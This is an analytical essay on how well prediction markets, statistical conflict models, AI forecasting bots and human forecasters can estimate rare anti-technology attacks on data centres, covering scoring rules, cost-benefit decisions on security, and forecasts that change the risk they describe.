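Prediction markets have a good record overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied. But the analysis found systematic over- and underestimates in some highly consequential areas. A platform can be well calibrated across a million questions and still be badly wrong about a few hundred on terrorism.

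Infectious disease is a closer analogy than elections or sport, because outbreaks also spread from case to case and the traders are seldom specialists. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) found that markets predicted disease less well than simple rules did. Markets can react to news within minutes, but they can also overreact. When hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic that year at 19 per cent, according to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026). The price later fell to 5 per cent. Doctors had learned more about the outbreak by then, so 19 per cent may have been reasonable at the time, but a forecaster should be wary of any price taken in the days after a shocking event.

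Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* argues that prediction markets are most useful for monitoring risk, because people want to bet on such questions and others want to read the answers. Its examples, such as whether there will be a military strike within days or a bank failure within weeks, are questions that resolve quickly. But a question about arson at a data centre within a year pays out slowly, and a trader who thinks a price of 7 per cent should be 2 per cent can earn very little by correcting it.

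### Statistical models of conflict

ViEWS, a system from researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict by country and month. ACLED's Conflict Alert System forecasts the number of violent events months ahead. The fair test of either is whether it beats a simple baseline, such as repeating the average of recent months. That baseline is hard to beat because most peaceful places stay peaceful and most wars continue. A model is most useful in the few cases where violence starts or stops, which are also the hardest to predict.

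Even a model that beat the baseline in every war would help little with the 2027 question, because it would be trained on thousands of battles and bombings, while the United States has had at most one qualifying attack on a data centre. The baseline forecast for these attacks is zero every month, which has been correct except perhaps in June 2026.

Pakalapati and Davis built a model for American police that uses the most similar past incidents to forecast when and where political violence will kill someone. About one in ten of the incidents in their data involved a death. Only 6.1 per cent of American counties had two or more incidents of any kind between 2020 and 2024. For a data centre in almost any other county, the model has no local history to use.

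### AI systems

AI systems have quickly caught up with good human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94 per cent of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

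The choice of bot still matters, since the team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. On other tests, AI did at least as well as human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in first place in the Metaculus Cup on 20 August, ahead of every human. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has changed his mind. He works with an AI forecasting company.

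The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from the institute's own benchmark. The critique *The copier line* points out that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price on some questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none demonstrably beat it. There is hardly any market to copy for attacks on technology, so a bot that does well by starting from a price set by thousands of traders could do much worse when the price comes from three people.

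Very little of this evidence concerns rare attacks. The contests cover hundreds of questions on subjects such as car deliveries, elections and interest rates, and their results are averages across those questions. The closest resolved case is a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about attacks on critical infrastructure in G20 countries, which appears from its exclusions to have mainly concerned cyber-attacks. The crowd's final forecast was 4 per cent, and no qualifying attack happened. One question is not enough to show which kind of forecaster to trust. For the 2027 question, a sensible approach is to give several good AI systems and a few trained forecasters the incident list and ask each for an independent estimate. If their estimates differ, they should explain why before anyone averages them.

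### Manifold's prices for attacks on AI

The only earlier public forecasts of attacks on AI that had numbers seem to be the questions on Manifold.

| Question | Date | Price | Traders | Play money traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack on OpenAI before 2027 | April 2025 | 17% | 46 | 5,922 |
| The same | December 2025 | 17% | 50 | 6,272 |
| The same | 19 April 2026 | 26% | 61 | About 7,400 |
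| Data centre attacked to oppose AI by 2030 | April 2026 | 89% | 21 | About 3,000 |
| AI data centre bombed before 2027 | June 2026 | 7% | 3 | 130 |

The attack rate implied by the OpenAI market rose more than the price did, because the time left for an attack was shrinking. In April 2025, a price of 17 per cent with some 20 months left implied about 0.11 attacks a year. The same price in December implied 0.18, although traders may not have looked at the question again. After the firebombing of Altman's home, 26 per cent with eight months left implied 0.43 a year, four times the rate of a year earlier. One Manifold user placed a bet of 150 units of play money "because of recent events".

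That price was almost certainly too high for a question that requires a death. The middle estimate of the chance of a fatal attack on *any* technology target in Europe or North America is 22 per cent over a whole year, and traders put the risk to one company higher than that over eight months. No known attack has killed anyone at OpenAI. If the question resolves as no, the price from before the firebombing will have been the better forecast.

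The 89 per cent price on Manifold's data centre question mainly reflects traders' expectations about whether the question's author would count the airstrike on Sharif University in Tehran. The user who argued that the strike should settle the question had also bought 1,000 units of "yes", about a third of all the trading. Quoting this price as the chance that activists will attack a data centre would be a serious mistake.

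Only three people had traded on the bombing question, and Manifold gives every new user 1,000 units, so a single newcomer could have staked seven times as much as all three combined. The 7 per cent estimate may also score badly because of an attack unrelated to activists. Ukrainian drones struck three data centres in October 2026 belonging to Yandex, which develops AI. If credible reports establish that one of the three meets the question's definition of an AI data centre, the answer is yes.

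In 2025, Manifold said its forecasts were on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That is excellent for a question near 50 per cent, but if an event's true chance is 2 per cent, a four-point error could produce a forecast of 6 per cent, three times the actual risk. The average also covers all the site's questions, many of which attract far more trading than those about attacks on technology targets.

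### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave 4 per cent to an event that did not happen:

(0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016

If the event had happened, the score would have been (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 on every question. In early April 2026, Sempere reported a 44 per cent chance that Viktor Orbán's party would win Hungary's election. The party lost a week later, so the forecast scored 0.19, slightly better than 0.25.

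Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters averaged 0.081 on ForecastBench in October 2025 and the AI model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101. The RAND crowd's 0.0016 is about a fiftieth of the superforecasters' average, but only because its question was about something unlikely. A forecaster who predicts "no attack" for all 10,000 sites would score 0.001 if ten were hit. It is therefore better to compare a forecaster's score with the score from using the base rate as the forecast on the same questions.

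The 2027 question will provide very little evidence of anyone's forecasting skill. If the true chance is 25 per cent, for example, the outcome will barely help distinguish a forecaster who said 25 per cent from one who said 10.

| | No attack | Attack | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 25% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| Forecast of 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.2100 |

The first forecaster is right and has the better expected score, but the second will score better whenever there is no attack, which is three times out of four. The expected gap between their scores is only 0.0225, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 on a single question. To be reasonably sure of telling the two apart, a judge would need about 130 independent questions of this kind, which would take about 130 years at one question a year.

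The Brier score also penalises forecasts near zero too lightly when an attack happens. A forecast of 1 per cent then scores 0.98 and a forecast of 0.1 per cent scores 0.998, almost the same, although the second gave the attack a tenth of the chance. An insurer who relied on the second could have charged a tenth of the right premium. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates the two more clearly, at 4.6 and 6.9. It also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if an attack happens, which discourages forecasters from calling an attack impossible.

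### Questions that would give more to score

Forecasters can build a record faster with events that are less severe and more frequent. Four examples would suit this subject:

- Will at least one new act of sabotage with a stated anti-technology motive hit infrastructure in Europe or North America next month? At 3.75 such attacks a year, the starting forecast is 27 per cent.
- Will the Bridging Divides Initiative's first published count of threats against local officials for next month exceed a set number?
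- Will American prosecutors file a charge next month that alleges a threat of violence against a data centre, an AI company's staff or an official who backs a data centre?
- Will police report deliberate damage of any kind, excluding theft, at an American data centre or building site next month?

Asking these four questions every month in three regions would yield up to 144 answers a year, although some questions would need local sources instead of the American ones. The answers would amount to fewer than 144 independent tests, because one well-publicised attack could produce threats, charges and damage in the same month. They would still show within a year or two whether events that a forecaster gives a 27 per cent chance happen about 27 per cent of the time.

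One weakness of these questions is that someone who forecasts threats well may not forecast fires well, because threats and attacks have often moved in different directions. The first and last questions are the best guides to the 2027 question because they concern physical acts. None of the four questions should count lawful protest.

### From a probability to a decision

A precaution is worth buying when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost:

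probability of an attack × loss if it happens × share of the loss prevented > cost

Suppose new cameras and patrols cost a data centre $20,000 a year and would halve the $50 million loss from a fire. They pay for themselves if the yearly chance of such a fire is above $20,000 / $25 million, or one in 1,250.

The 2027 forecast implies about 0.58 anti-technology attacks a year on American data centres, including those that leave no evidence of motive. With 6,000 sites, the annual risk per site is about one in 10,000. An average site should not buy the precaution for protection against these attacks alone. That holds across the forecast's range, from 10 per cent (one in 28,000 per site) to 45 per cent (one in 5,000). A site with at least eight times the average risk should buy it. The cameras may also be worthwhile at any site if they deter thieves, who are a far more common problem.

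The range matters more to somebody who protects every site at once. A national programme that costs $10 million a year and also prevents half the loss from the same $50 million fire would save about $14 million a year if the forecast is 25 per cent, but only $5 million if it is 10 per cent. A better forecast is worth paying for here, because the programme saves more than it costs at 25 per cent but not at 10 per cent.

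The size of the loss matters more than the probability. The Mesa explosion did nearly $148,000 of damage. If that were typical, the national programme would save about $43,000 a year, and it would cost more than it saved at any probability in the range. Most attacks are probably closer to Mesa than to $50 million, but a few very costly ones could account for most of the average loss. A buyer should try several losses in the formula before debating whether the probability is 20 or 25 per cent.

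The rule needs adjusting when the loss could ruin someone. A company with many sites can absorb the cost of one fire, while the owner of a single site might sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid bankruptcy. Money is also a poor measure of the loss when a councillor faces a small chance of being shot.

### Forecasts that prevent or advertise an attack

Publishing a forecast can change the risk it describes, so a useful forecast can still look wrong. Suppose the chance of an attack is 40 per cent, and owners would halve it by tightening security if a published forecast reached 30 per cent. Publishing a forecast of 40 per cent would lower the true chance to 20 per cent, making the forecast too high. If the published forecast were 20 per cent, owners would not act, and it would be too low because the true chance would remain 40 per cent.

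The solution is to publish two forecasts, such as a 40 per cent chance of an attack if security stays as it is and a 20 per cent chance if owners tighten it. Only the forecast whose condition is met gets a score. The forecaster has to define "tighten" in advance, perhaps as a set number of operators adding patrols. Otherwise, a forecaster could claim to have prevented any predicted attack that didn't happen.

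A year without incidents after a warning could mean that the warning worked or that it was false. A better test would be to give extra patrols to a randomly chosen half of the sites in a region and compare the two groups. Arson is too rare for such a trial to detect a difference within a reasonable time, but trespass and minor damage might be common enough.

The opposite danger is that a forecast encourages an attack. A ranked list of the sites most likely to be attacked could suggest targets to someone who had not yet chosen one, while a national figure of 25 per cent gives an attacker nothing to use. Forecasters should therefore publish national or regional figures and send anything about a particular site to its owner or the police.

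Prediction markets add another problem, because a person planning an attack could bet on it and then decide the outcome. In 2003 the Pentagon abandoned a planned market on events in the Middle East after senators objected that people could bet on terrorism. People with inside knowledge may already trade on other events. Scientific American reports that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets, placed hours before the announcement, on the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize.

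Traders have little to gain from the Manifold questions because the sums are small and the site's play money cannot be cashed out. In 2025, however, Manifold offered cash prizes on selected questions. Questions about attacks on people or buildings should use only play money, even though real money might attract more traders and produce more accurate prices.
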